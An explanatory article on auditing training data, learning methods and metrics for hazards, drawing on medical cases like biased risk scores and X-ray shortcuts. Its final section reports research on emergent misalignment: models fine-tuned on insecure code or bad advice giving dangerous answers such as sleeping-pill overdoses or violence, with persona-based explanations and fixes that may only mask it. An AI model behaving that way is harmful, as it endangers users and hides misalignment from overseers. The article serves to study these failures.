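# Auditing training data, learning methods and evaluation metrics for hazards in machine-learning systems

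## What makes data, a learning method or a metric a hazard?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule, called a model, from examples, whereas ordinary software follows a rule that a programmer wrote. Banks use models to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans and carmakers to detect pedestrians. A model can do harm even when its code runs as intended, because the examples left people out, the learning method favoured the wrong rule, or the developers measured success badly. An audit is a systematic check of data, model or tests against stated requirements, by either the developer or an outsider. One reason to do an audit is to find such weaknesses before they hurt anyone.

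### From data to deployment

The stages of building a model are known as the pipeline. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow an invented loan-approval system through it. A team first decides whose data it wants, such as everyone in a state or everyone who has applied for a loan before. It then gathers records on a sample of those people. Some of the recorded facts, such as income, debts and occupation, become the features, which are the model's inputs. Another, whether the person paid back an earlier loan, becomes the label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict. In other projects, people have to supply the labels by judging each example.

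Next the team cleans the data. It fills in missing credit histories, groups job titles into broad categories and rescales income to between 0 and 1. Then it splits the records. Out of 1,000 people, 600 might go into a training set, 100 into a validation set and 300 into a test set. The team picks a type of model, such as a neural network, and a loss function, which is a formula that turns each wrong prediction into a penalty. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the average penalty on the 600 training records is low. Usually the team trains several versions, scores each on the 100 validation records and keeps the best. The last step is the held-out test, in which the team runs the best version on the 300 test records, which it has not used in any choice so far.

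The team also has to choose which errors to count. Applicants care most about false negatives, where the model turns down someone who would have repaid, while lenders may care more about false positives, where it approves someone who then defaults. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, so someone must set the cut-off above which the bank lends. The bank then deploys the system, and loan officers start acting on what it shows them.

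### What a held-out test can support

The 300 test records are new to the model, so a good score on them is evidence that it has done more than memorize the 600 answers it was trained on. But they come from the same 1,000 people, so the score estimates how often the model will err on other people picked in the same way. If the team sampled only city branches, the bank has an estimate for city applicants and very little evidence about farmers.

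Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) point out in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* that relying on held-out accuracy means assuming the training data and the deployment environment have identical distributions, which is often false in real use. In their example, the developers of a customer-service chatbot need to know how well it handles misspellings, unusual grammar and dialects, as well as its success rate on held-out conversations.

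Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the inputs it receives in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces it to three causes. The training data may cover only some of the conditions in which the system will run. The developers may have trained on simulations, often because real examples of rare dangers are hard to collect. Or the mix of cases may change, so that situations that were rare in training become common. This last change happens when a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients uses a university hospital's imaging model.

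Even a small shift can matter. The National Academies describe a drone controller that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second in 2023. After a slight change to the track, human champions beat it easily.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers defined most of the terms needed here before machine learning became common. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Its online dictionary, Electropedia (2013), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Definitions of harm vary. The machinery standard ISO 12100, as quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), limits harm to physical injury and damage to health. That definition suits factory machinery but excludes nearly all the harm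 a loan model can do to a person. Suresh and Guttag use a broader definition that includes allocative harm, when a system withholds loans or jobs from some group, and representational harm, when it stereotypes one.

The definition "potential source of harm" is broad enough to cover a dataset. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing hazards in complex systems, defines a hazard more strictly, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions around it. A nuclear plant releasing radioactive material is in a hazardous state, but whether anyone dies also depends on where the nearest town lies and on the wind, which the plant's engineers can't control. Leveson and Thomas also warn against confusing hazards with their causes. For example, brake failure is a cause, and the hazard it leads to is a vehicle that doesn't keep a safe distance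 from obstacles.

Strictly, a hazard is a behaviour of a system, such as a bank's system turning down farmers who would have repaid their loans. A limitation is a weakness in the data, learning method, model or metric that can cause hazardous behaviour. A dataset can have limitations, but it is never itself a hazard, because a stored file harms nobody on its own. People can speak loosely of hazardous data as long as the auditor still asks which behaviour of which system is hazardous, and under which conditions of use.

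### How a limitation leads to harm

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces how a limitation in the training data or the model's architecture can lead to harm. The limitation leaves the trained model with an insufficiency, meaning some kind of input that it handles badly. The insufficiency stays hidden until the model meets a triggering condition, an input that exposes it, and gives a wrong output. Many systems have a later check that can catch the error, such as a redundant calculation, a plausibility test or a filter that suppresses outputs on unfamiliar inputs. If the check fails too, the system takes an unsafe action, which causes harm if somebody is in the way.

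A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits the pattern. According to the National Academies, an autonomous Uber vehicle encountered a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road at night, which was the triggering condition. The perception system kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. No downstream component compensated for this, the car braked late, and she died. This account starts from the trigger, so an auditor would also have to find what in the data or the architecture had made the classifier so unstable.

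Burton's vocabulary comes from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard about systems that cause harm without malfunctioning. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard deals with two kinds of insufficiency: incomplete requirements and technical limits on performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives an example of each. The designers may specify too little braking for some situation, or the obstacle detector may miss too many obstacles.

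In machine learning the two kinds overlap. An ordinary component has a written specification, but a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, as the National Academies observe. If no example shows a person pushing a bicycle in the dark, the requirements have a gap, and performance probably does too. The usual software checks, such as those for division by zero, won't find it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which gives guidance to carmakers, treats malfunctions and insufficiencies separately, proposes a model of what causes insufficiencies, and includes a part on the safety analysis of datasets.

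Burton also writes down what it would mean for such a system to be safe. For every input *i* that meets a set of assumptions *A* about the operating conditions, the output of the system *M* must meet a set of guarantees *G*:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Nobody can check the guarantees for every input, so engineers settle for showing that they hold with high enough probability, which they estimate by counting failures in a test. But the count depends on the mix of inputs in the test. A hypothetical detector that misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night would miss 1.45% on a test set where 95% of the pedestrians appear in daytime, but 5.5% on a route where half of them are out after dark. Burton argues that nobody can fully know the true mix for something as varied as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

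### Seven sources of harm

Burton says less about the kinds of limitation, so Suresh and Guttag's typology of sources of harm is useful here. Their first draft listed six sources, and the version they published in 2021 lists seven. They call each one a "bias", though they admit that the word is overloaded.

Historical bias can arise even from perfect data. Word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, learn from ordinary text to associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. These associations accurately reflect the text, but a system built on the embeddings repeats the stereotype.

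Representation bias means that the sample has too few examples of some group the model will be used on. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it were significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India.

Measurement bias comes from a bad proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. American courts have used risk scores that treat arrests as a proxy for crime. Police watch minority communities more closely, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. One such score, COMPAS, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk significantly more often than white defendants.

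Aggregation bias results from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. A general-purpose language tool, for example, will misread the tweets of gang-involved teenagers in Chicago, because words that look like a threat may be lyrics by a local rapper. Learning bias, added in 2021, comes from the training procedure. Compressing a model to save space, or training it not to reveal individual records, tends to preserve its accuracy on common cases but reduce it on rare ones.

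The last two concern testing and use. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests or poorly chosen metrics. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common face benchmark and 4.4% in another, so commercial face-analysis tools could do far worse on this group without the benchmarks showing it. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its purpose, as when a court uses a score that predicts reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

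These cases all date from 2021 or earlier and describe products as they were then, but the mechanisms don't depend on the product. More than one mechanism can operate in the same system.

It is important to tell these hazards apart because they need different repairs. The 2019 draft of Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* illustrates this with two invented engineers. The first is building a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a dataset of job candidates rated by human assessors, and his model is much less likely to find women suitable. He also collects many more records of women, but his model's results don't change.

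The difference is in the labels. An annotator can see from a photograph whether someone is smiling, but nobody can tell from a file whether a candidate would be good at the job, so the dataset uses assessors' ratings as a proxy. If the assessors mark women down, new records will carry the same bias, and the extra data will only make the model better at predicting the assessors' ratings. In the paper's formal terms, collecting more data changes the sampling function, which picks people out of the population, but the fault in the co-worker's case was in the measurement function, which turns a person's real qualities into a recorded label.

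This made-up story shows that two different faults can look the same from outside, since both engineers saw a model that performed worse for women. An auditor who reports only that gap has not told either engineer what to do. The story is not evidence of how common either fault is.

The published version uses a heart-attack detector instead of a smile detector, which makes the case less clear. Suresh and Guttag note that doctors underdiagnose some groups. If the hospital had been missing heart attacks in women, the extra records would contain the same missed diagnoses and wouldn't solve the first engineer's problem either.

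### Why a low average error is not safety

There is a further difficulty with the quantity that training minimises. In the standard method, training looks for the model *h* with the lowest average loss over the *m* training examples:

(1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here *xᵢ* is the input of example *i*, *yᵢ* is its label, and *L* is the penalty for the gap between the label and the prediction. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argue in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that this is not always enough where mistakes can be severe. They define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. Risk is expected cost, and calculating it requires knowing the odds. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove, including ignorance of the odds. An outcome counts as a harm only if its cost passes some threshold.

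Part of their case is that the loss function measures the distance between a prediction and a label, without accounting for whether an error could kill someone. Suppose that in 1,000 images, one detector's only errors are 20 vans it classified as lorries, and another's are 10 pedestrians it failed to detect. The second detector has half the error rate but is more dangerous on the road.

The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the model is used on, and the developers may have no way of finding out. Even if the distribution is right, rare kinds of case may be missing from the sample, and the model's answers on those cases depend on the built-in biases of its learning method. Averages also describe the long run, so a clinic that uses a model on thirty patients can get results far worse than the average, even if the model is the best one possible.

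One remedy is to change the loss so that a missed pedestrian counts a thousand times more. The National Academies suggest something similar, called cost-sensitive learning. This solves the problem with the vans and lorries, but it doesn't help with situations that are absent from the data. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists think probabilities can capture all uncertainty. Even if they can, the developer would still have to get those probabilities from somewhere other than the training set.

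Average error is still a useful measure. Where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, as in placing advertisements, Varshney and Alemzadeh don't require more than a low average error. For safety-critical uses, the National Academies came to a similar view nine years later, finding that current machine-learning components fall short because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

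### What an audit examines

An audit covers the data, the learning method, the model and the metric. For the data, the auditor asks who is in the sample, who is missing, and what each label actually records. For the method, the auditor asks what the loss function rewards and which cases the training procedure handles worse to improve the average.

Auditors need to examine the trained model itself, even when the data and method look sound, because one training procedure can produce many models that score alike on held-out tests but behave differently elsewhere. This problem is called underspecification. When auditing the metric, they check what the score counts, which examples it covers, and whether a better score would mean less harm. Safety engineers also have formal hazard-analysis methods for linking a dangerous behaviour to its possible causes.

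Deployment bias fits none of the four well, since the fault may lie with a court or a bank that uses a decent model for the wrong purpose. An auditor can catch it only if the requirements specify the system's intended use.

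## How do gaps and errors in training data cause failures?

When a model fails for some people, developers often collect more data, but whether that works depends on what was wrong with the data. The training set may have too few examples of some group. Its labels may record the wrong quantity, or its medical records may reflect how doctors treated each patient as well as how ill the patient was. It may also contain a feature that predicts the answer only in that sample.

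The best-documented cases come from medicine, where researchers can compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient. Most date from 2015 to 2019 and involve older models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers checked whether much larger models have some of the same faults.

### Missing and rare groups

A model's overall error is the sum of its errors in each group, weighted by the group's share of the test set:

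overall error = Σ (share of group g) × (error in group g)

Suppose a model errs 3% of the time on a group that makes up 95% of patients, and 30% of the time on the other 5%. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.35%. A hospital that sees only this rate has little reason to suspect that the model errs so often on the smaller group.

Training tends to neglect the small group because its error rate has little weight in the total. Halving that group's error from 30% to 15% lowers the total by 0.75 percentage points. Reducing the large group's error from 3% to 2.2% lowers it by slightly more, and the training set has nineteen times as many examples from the large group to learn from.

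Suresh and Guttag point out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a perfectly representative sample will probably produce a less reliable model for that group, because the sample contains few examples of it. A representative test set has the same shortage. A test on 300 people would include about 15 members of the group, so one extra mistake would raise the group's measured error rate by nearly 7 percentage points.

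A well-known case is a model for predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal condition that doctors treat more successfully when they catch it early. Google's subsidiary DeepMind built the model in 2019 to predict the condition up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, the model predicted 55.8% of the episodes that occurred in hospital, but 93.6% of the patients in its data were male, leaving roughly 45,000 women.

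Researchers at the University of Michigan rebuilt parts of DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney injury, then trained and tested their version using 278,813 hospital stays at the VA and 165,359 at their own university. The rebuilt model performed worse for women in both places, according to the university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. This is indirect evidence about DeepMind's model, because that was a neural network and the rebuilt one consisted of decision trees.

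The team then extended the model from 160 trees to 170, using data from Michigan's more balanced mix of patients. This improved overall predictions at Michigan and narrowed the gap between the sexes there, but it widened the gap among VA patients. The researchers still found a difference after matching women from the two health systems on their characteristics, and they ruled out sample size as the explanation. They suspect that VA doctors treat men and women differently. If so, the gap was partly due to how the hospitals had cared for women, not just to a shortage of women in the data.

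Later studies are more reassuring about kidney models in general. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* tested two models on intensive-care patients, including how well a model trained on one sex worked on the other. Some accuracy scores rise automatically when a condition is more common, so the study corrected for the different rates of kidney injury. After that correction, neither model had trouble with the sex it wasn't trained on. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* measured a different model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUC was about 0.82 to 0.84 for both women and men. These results don't show that DeepMind's model works as well for women as for men, but they do show that kidney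 models needn't be worse for women, and that part of a measured gap can come from the choice of score.

Gaps in training data can also make a model less accurate when conditions change. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* tested a skin-lesion classifier whose training images came from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin. The classifier identified 79.7% of 350 lesions correctly from such images, but only 68.9% from ordinary close-up photographs. Accuracy fell disproportionately for some lesion types that were scarce in the training set.

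### When the label is a proxy

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose which patients with complex needs will get extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Outsiders can usually see only a commercial model's outputs, but the researchers also had this model's inputs and training objective, and data on the patients' later health. The main sample was 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

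The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Using predicted cost as a proxy for need, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The score predicted spending about equally well for the two groups. Among patients in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the score badly understated Black patients' need relative to that of White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

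Hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately has to score a Black patient below an equally sick White patient. Random labelling errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but these did not because they consistently understated how sick Black patients were.

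To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models on the hospital's records, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable costs" here are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
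|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models found costly and sick patients reasonably well, so a developer comparing their accuracy could have justified choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients in the group nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

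Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates, would have made this 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, but kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it doesn't show how patients would fare under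 a corrected score.

The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is a better proxy for need than dollars spent, but it probably still understates the needs of people who struggle to get care. A condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often will have more undiagnosed illness.

### Records shaped by past decisions

Accurate labels can still be misleading. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) recounts that one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients.

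In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that followed the rule learned from this pattern would have classed asthmatics as low-risk and sent them home, depriving them of the care that had kept their risk low.

From such records, a model can estimate

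P(death | the patient's features, the care that such patients usually received)

but a doctor who is deciding whether to admit someone needs

P(death | the patient's features, sent home)

The two are close for patients whom hospitals often sent home but far apart for asthmatics. The records contain few asthmatics who went home, whose outcomes could reveal the difference.

A held-out test won't detect the problem, because the hospitals treated the test patients the same way. The asthma rule makes predictions for those patients more accurate, so correcting it may well lower the test score.

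Neural networks were the most accurate models in the 1990s project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The project still chose logistic regression for use on real patients. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. They knew ways to correct the pattern in the neural network too, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they worried because they couldn't see what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned to rate them as low-risk, which would have put them in danger.

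Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the same work. It adds up risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, which are much harder to read. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the researchers could remove it by deleting or redrawing one graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that early treatment explained these patterns too, but they wanted to investigate before editing the model. Someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether a suspicious pattern found in a readable model is dangerous.

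Nobody ran the planned trial with the neural network, so the case doesn't show how many patients the network would have harmed. It does show that a model's suitability depends on its intended use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides for a talk, describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The same model needs repair before any doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

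### Shortcuts

In the asthma case, the model learned a real effect of treatment. Other models learn features unrelated to the patient's health. Such a feature is called a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data but not after the model is deployed.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from Indiana University's network as an outside test. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. When they pooled the two collections, Mount Sinai supplied 27% of the images and 91% of the pneumonia cases. Ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

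A network can exploit this only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. The team trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

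The held-out test made the pneumonia network look much better than it was at any single site. The network, trained on the pooled images, reached an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test images. It reached only 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, because recognising the hospital could not help when every image came from the same one. On the Indiana images it reached 0.815.

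To test this explanation, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana's. With a stronger link between hospital and disease, where 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899, but the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

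Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken in the inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The wards also had a higher rate of pneumonia. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only after looking through the images by hand.

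Testing a model at other hospitals can fail to expose some misleading clues. X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a chest tube, because doctors have already begun treatment. A network that detects the tube rather than the collapsed lung may score well on any test set with such X-rays, but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

Skin-cancer software has a similar weakness. In *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Fink and Toberer (2019) tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe on 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The violet ink surgeons use to mark skin raised the network's melanoma scores, which led to more false alarms on harmless moles, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019). A plausible explanation is that surgeons often mark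 lesions they already find suspicious, so ink and cancer appear together in the training images. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, linked the false alarms to the ink. Zech and colleagues call heat maps inexact, so the change in scores is the stronger evidence. The sample is small, but the network was an approved product and the ink is routine in clinics.

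### Shortcuts in larger models

A medical foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images, which developers then adapt to particular diagnoses. Results so far are mixed on whether training on images from many hospitals teaches these models to ignore which hospital an image came from. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark, PathoROB, that tested 20 foundation models for pathology, the study of tissue samples, on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. The patches covered 28 biological classes. Several of the models grouped the images more by medical centre than by biology.

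The review warns that this doesn't prove a model relies on the centre for diagnosis. A network may encode a clue and never use it. Stronger evidence comes from changing the clue or breaking its link with the label, as Zech and colleagues did with disease rates. PathoROB included such a test, which deliberately tied centres to labels. Greater access to technical clues was associated with more errors in the tasks that followed. So at least some recent models remain vulnerable when hospital and disease are correlated in the data that developers use to adapt them.

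Adapting a foundation model often involves fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The review finds that retraining more of the network doesn't necessarily give it more opportunity to learn shortcuts. That depends on which information the adaptation rewards the model for keeping.

Researchers are also trying to remove shortcuts directly. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts, and a single dataset can contain several. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) addresses several shortcuts at once by training a network to separate the features it uses for diagnosis from those that carry spurious information. The training minimises how much one set of features reveals about the other. The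 paper reports that this method reduced reliance on multiple shortcuts in three collections of X-ray and MRI images.

Deciding what counts as spurious is difficult. A disease may look different in older patients, and a method that forces a network to ignore every sign of age could make its diagnoses worse. The 2026 review says more generally that such methods can remove a genuine shortcut, suppress a legitimate medical difference, or do both.

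### When more data helps

More records of the same kind reduce random error, so they help most with rare groups whose labels are sound but whose cases are too few for a model to learn a reliable pattern. Collecting extra cases from the rare group is more efficient than enlarging the whole dataset, which would leave the group's share unchanged. Even then, the kidney study shows that the new data should come from the place where the hospital will use the model, since Michigan's records helped at Michigan but widened the gap at the VA.

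Pooling groups can also worsen performance when the groups need different models. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* compared one model trained on all patients with separate models for women and men. Across five splits of the data, the women's model had an AUC between 0.821 and 0.946, while the general model's AUC on women ranged from 0.760 to 0.838. The men's model also outperformed the general model on men. The wide range suggests that chance played a large part, so this is weak evidence against pooling, but it is a reason to compare the two approaches before assuming that the larger training set will produce a better model.

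As with the job candidates' ratings, neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model will fix a bad proxy. The solution in Obermeyer's case was a different label for the patients already in the dataset. This can take a lot of work, because someone has to decide what to measure instead and find it in the records.

More records from the same hospitals wouldn't have fixed the asthma problem either, because they would only have given a more precise estimate of how asthmatics fare in intensive care. Records from hospitals that treated asthmatics differently might help, if such hospitals exist and their patients are comparable. The cleanest solution would be to assign care at random, but Caruana and colleagues note that this is usually unethical. Developers therefore have to combine the data they have with medical knowledge about how patients came to receive their treatment.

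Whether more data helps with shortcuts depends on what the developer adds. In the X-ray study, adding data from a second hospital with a very different rate of pneumonia created the shortcut. Yet the network trained on both hospitals did at least as well on the Indiana images as the networks trained on one, with an AUC of 0.815 against 0.725 for NIH and 0.756 for Mount Sinai, though the margins of error overlap. The extra data may also have helped the network learn useful signs of pneumonia. Equalising the disease rates meant that recognising the hospital no longer helped predict pneumonia, but a developer can balance a dataset this way only after noticing which feature needs balancing.

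## How can a small part of a language model's training data change its behaviour?

Flawed data in the hospital cases led to bad predictions about the kinds of patient or image it described, but in a language model the damage can spread to unrelated subjects. Researchers have made a model give dangerous personal advice by training it on flawed code, and have passed a trait from one model to another through lists of numbers that showed no sign of the trait.

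A language model is a neural network that continues text, and developers turn it into a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across much of the internet. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, explains that this teaches the network to imitate all kinds of writers, including malicious ones. Later training specialises it to write the replies of one character, a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset changes the network that produces all of the assistant's replies, so its effects can extend beyond the dataset's subject.

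### From insecure code to dangerous advice

Training a language model on one narrow bad behaviour can produce many others, an effect called "emergent misalignment". A model is misaligned when it behaves in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The fine-tuned model suggested large doses of sleeping pills to a bored user and recommended violence or fraud to one who wanted money fast.

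A control model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did one trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The assistant's replies were identical in both insecure-code datasets, so the flawed code alone didn't explain the misalignment. It also mattered that users in the original dataset hadn't asked for flaws. The researchers then compared the original insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" one, which complies with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often but showed more misalignment on several tests, so its training had done more than remove its safeguards.

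Other bad data has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every dataset caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice. Subtle errors are also harder for auditors to spot. Models can also become misaligned by learning to cheat on coding tasks, but in that case the fault is in how developers measure success.

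Evans says that weaker models showed much less misalignment after training on the insecure code, perhaps because they didn't understand what was wrong with giving it to an unsuspecting user. Other narrow datasets did affect them. Even a badly affected model may answer the same question harmfully once and helpfully the next time.

### Why the behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components called features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their account, the network learns to imitate bad characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on insecure code would then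 strengthen such a character, because doing so makes that code more probable, and the model would also adopt the character's other behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in open models to web documents about villains and domination.

A network could in principle learn to write bad code without changing its other behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) got a model to learn such a narrow behaviour by adding a term to the loss function. But the general version, which also affects the model's behaviour elsewhere, fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances. This helps explain why ordinary training produces it.

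Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal representations. Prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the prompts perfectly. Telling a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern. Rewriting the data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average without changing the content.

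These findings suggest that the model doesn't switch character entirely, but they are consistent with a character from pretraining that comes out more strongly on prompts resembling the fine-tuning data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view, since it identifies the persona in the network before any harmful fine-tuning. Whichever explanation is right, Li and colleagues' work shows that auditors can partly predict which prompts will produce bad responses, but they need the original model as well as the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its later alignment scores on particular prompts.

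### Remedies that can hide the problem

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse, at least on standard tests. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more cautious about such rapid recoveries. They trained a smaller open model on risky financial advice, and 40 safe examples seemed to repair it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

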